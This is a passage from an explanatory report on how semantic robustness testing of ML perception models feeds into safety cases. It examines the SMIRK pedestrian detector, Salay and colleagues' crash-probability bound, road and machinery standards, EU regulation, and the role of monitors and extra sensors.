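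The hazard analysis identified two ways SMIRK could cause harm. It could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it could brake for no reason, which the driver cannot counteract.

Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow domain: country roads without other traffic, speeds up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian, clear daylight with the sun overhead, and clean sensors. This excludes most of the variations that semantic tests examine. Those left are mainly the pedestrian's pose, size and appearance, and each has its own robustness requirement. The team kept some of the simulator's eight human figures, including the only child, out of the training images. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 images.

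| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the limit on false detections only with the monitor, but the monitor made it miss nearly 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres, where the car has least time to stop. The detailed results show that all 2,762 additional misses occurred within this distance and that most were of men. Misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of women rose from 74 to 87. The monitor had its own semantic robustness problem, because it rejected some pedestrians depending on how they looked. The overall miss rate stayed well below 7%, and the discussion of difficult groups focuses on children.

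SMIRK also keeps ignoring an object once the monitor has rejected it, whatever later images show, so one early wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for a person at all.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the five-image sequences. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the written one.

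The system tests have a similar problem. The team selected 25 of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, intending to cover every pair of settings. But six appearances and five walking directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of these pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. Only one scenario has the pedestrian moving straight towards the car.

In that scenario the car started at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. In another, it hit the pedestrian at 3.11 m/s. Both collisions count as successful tests because SMIRK only had to begin braking at the first opportunity to pass, which it did in all 25 scenarios. In the faster collision, the car and the pedestrian were 20 metres apart, with about a second before impact. Hard braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second in that time, so something other than perception probably contributed.

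Borg and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes barely varied. The objects that should not trigger the brake were simple shapes such as cones and spheres, rather than the dogs, bins and signposts found on real roads. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. They did not systematically analyse how the safety case would apply to a real vehicle, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in one.

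### Linking missed images to crashes

SMIRK's limits come largely from earlier research on pedestrian detection, and they do not show how many collisions a 7% miss rate would cause. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose an argument that connects the two. For each hazard, they calculate an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception:

crash probability ≤ *E* × *M* × *C*

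*E* is how often the dangerous situation arises, *M* is the probability that the model then makes a hazardous sequence of errors, and *C* is the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. The limit for the whole perception component is the sum of the results for all listed hazards, plus an allowance for unlisted ones.

Semantic test results enter through *M*. Engineers estimate *M* separately for each condition and weight the estimates by how often each condition occurs, as with the rover's failure rate in the previous section. They use conditions that affect perception without restricting how the vehicle moves, such as lighting or the colour and shape of other cars. Weather records and vehicle sales figures could supply many of these frequencies.

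In the worked example, a car whose detector uses lidar approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Calculations and simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, could cause a crash. The tracker remembers a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts no more than 55 frames.

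Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate on real lidar frames, separately for ordinary and crowded scenes, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval:

| Scene | Largest likely share | Frames tested | Misses measured | Upper limit on misses | Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 4.3% | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

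Weighting the last column by the shares gives *M* = 0.01%, or one hazardous sequence in 10,000 approaches. They then assume that a vehicle is stopped at every intersection, that intersections are 500 metres apart, and that every hazardous sequence ends in a crash. The resulting limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 4.5 million.

This limit sounds very safe because it is a probability per frame. The car passes through 450 frames between intersections, so the limit allows one crash every 10,000 intersections, or about every 5,000 kilometres. The true rate could be much lower because several of the assumptions are pessimistic, but the calculation does not show that it is.

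Although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in crowded scenes, these scenes account for nearly 90% of the limit because 67 frames leave a lot of uncertainty. If the detector had the same miss rate on 1,479 crowded frames, the overall limit would be about nine times lower. Targeted testing can therefore greatly strengthen a safety case, provided that the additional frames fairly represent the condition, which images from a search for failures do not.

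The calculation also treats each miss as independent, which Salay and colleagues acknowledge is wrong for unusual cars. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 looked so unusual that the detector missed it in every frame, *M* would rise from 0.01% to 0.11%, and the limit would be one crash every 900 or so intersections. A semantic search is a good way to find such vehicles, but someone would then have to find out how common they are.

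For unlisted hazards, the team suggests starting from a US catalogue of driving situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. There is reason to doubt that assumption when a model fails on green vehicles, since human drivers don't make that mistake.

### What the road standards require

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A model can accelerate towards a green car even when its hardware and software are working as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise because the intended function is not good enough. It was still a draft when Borg and colleagues used it, and ISO published it in June 2022.

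Under ISO 21448, engineers identify the conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour and change the design if the risk is unacceptable. They then verify the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Semantic testing can contribute to both. A test set of green vehicles checks a known problem, while an open-ended search may reveal a new one. But engineers must also estimate how likely the system is to meet a hazardous scenario that remains unknown, which requires evidence from representative use. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so pixel changes computed to mislead a model are outside its scope unless they also represent something that could happen without an attacker.

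ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds a process for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It normally reviews a PAS after three years, so this one should be reviewed in late 2027. The PAS is not legally binding in itself, though regulators and customers may ask for compliance.

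*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, shows how to apply the specification to a traffic sign detector. Engineers first define the *input space*, which covers both road conditions and the format of the camera images. They must also report any part of the input space where the model does not meet its safety requirements, so that the designers of the whole vehicle can compensate. Semantic test failures, such as missed stop signs in low sun, enter the process at this step as known weaknesses that those designers must address.

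The example sets three requirements for stop signs. The model must detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, keep more than 99% of frames free of false detections, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. Hawkins bases the 95% figure on a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the frame rate and the stopping distance.

These rates are safe only if the rest of the vehicle compensates for the errors. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections would produce 360 an hour, so the software that processes the detections has to filter out nearly all of them. A detector could also meet the 95% requirement by recognising 95% of signs in every frame and the other 5% in none. A car with that detector would drive past one stop sign in 20 without stopping. To rule out such a detector, the team would have to add a requirement for each sign or for each condition.

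None of these documents sets a general pass mark for semantic robustness. They leave developers to derive one from the hazards of their own system, which is reasonable because the tolerable miss rate depends on speed, braking and other sensors. The danger is that developers will repeat an illustrative number until it becomes a standard. SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy, for instance, comes from an example in AMLAS, although the team checked that it was workable for their system.

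### Rules for other robots

Rovers, robot arms and inspection robots sold in the European Union come under machinery law. The new Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", rather than certify them themselves. "Self-evolving" clearly covers a model that keeps learning after sale. It is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trains and then freezes, like most of the models tested here.

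Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, but it gives no figure. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act also applied to learned safety components in machinery that needed independent assessment. Robot makers should check the amended text before relying on that version, because the overlap between the Act and machinery law affects which assessment they need.

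The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. It expresses the reliability of safety functions partly through *performance levels*, which correspond to ranges for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At level d, which is common for robots, this probability must be below one in a million. Engineers can calculate it for relays and control circuits from data on how often the parts fail. There is no comparable data for a camera model, and converting its failure rate per test image into a rate per hour requires the exposure and error sequences that Salay and colleagues calculate. Their limit for the stopped vehicle is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or 8,000 times the maximum for level d.

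In aviation, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The agency asks applicants to define the operational design domain of the learned component and to show that the model is stable and robust, including in adverse conditions. In November 2025 it proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI. Like AMLAS, EASA's approach specifies what the applicant must demonstrate and leaves the numerical targets to the safety assessment of each aircraft system.

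### Monitors, sensors and narrower domains

When semantic tests reveal a condition that the model cannot handle, engineers can add protection elsewhere in the system. In an AMLAS example, a self-driving car measures the light level and hands control to a human driver when it becomes too dark for the pedestrian detector. This works only if the driver has time to react. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, any warnings came immediately before impact.

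A monitor's benefit depends on how many of the dangerous inputs it detects. The rover in the previous section failed on 0.38% of images, with dust accounting for 0.20 percentage points. If a monitor stopped the rover in 90% of dusty images, dust would contribute 0.02 points and the total would fall to 0.20%. But if the monitor mainly missed the images on which the model also fails, the benefit could almost disappear. The monitor and the model therefore need testing on the same images.

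The monitor's input must also suit what it is meant to detect. SMIRK's developers first gave their monitor the whole image. This seemed promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but the monitor could not distinguish cones and spheres from pedestrians, so they restricted it to the area around the detected object. A real vehicle might need both kinds of monitor, one to recognise that the vehicle has left its domain and another to check individual objects.

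A second sensor can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the software combines the two. If two sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, and either can trigger the brakes, the car misses only 1%. If both must detect the pedestrian, as SMIRK requires of its radar and camera, the car misses 19%. Requiring both prevents many false alarms, but an engineer could not then cite the radar as a backup for pedestrians that the camera misses.

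Narrowing the domain is the simplest remedy, but the safety case then needs evidence that the robot will stay within the domain or stop safely when it leaves.

Field data can test several of these arguments at once. In a *shadow deployment*, the new model processes real camera images while an existing system controls the robot. This shows how often dust occurs and how the model responds, without putting anyone at risk. Because the model does not control the robot, a shadow deployment cannot show how the model's errors would build up, so closed-loop trials are still necessary.

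| Claim in the safety case | What semantic testing offers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements are correct and complete | Occasional counterexamples, such as a green-light rule that ignores pedestrians | Hazard analysis, expert review and simulation |
| The listed variations cover the domain | Some unlisted features, if the search is open-ended | Checklists, incident reports and field data |
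| The test images represent what the camera will see | Nothing by itself | Human checks and comparisons with real images |
| The model meets its requirement under each variation | Failures and a failure rate for each variation | Independent testers and valid images |
| Failures are rare enough in use | Failure rates to put into the calculation | The operational profile, independent tests and field data |
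| Perception failures rarely cause harm | Examples of errors to reproduce in simulation | Closed-loop tests, physical trials and independent sensors |
| The robot responds safely to conditions it cannot handle | Difficult images for testing the monitor | A runtime monitor, a safe stop or a restricted domain |
| The evidence still holds after an update or a move | Old failures to test again | A new search, an updated operational profile and continued monitoring |
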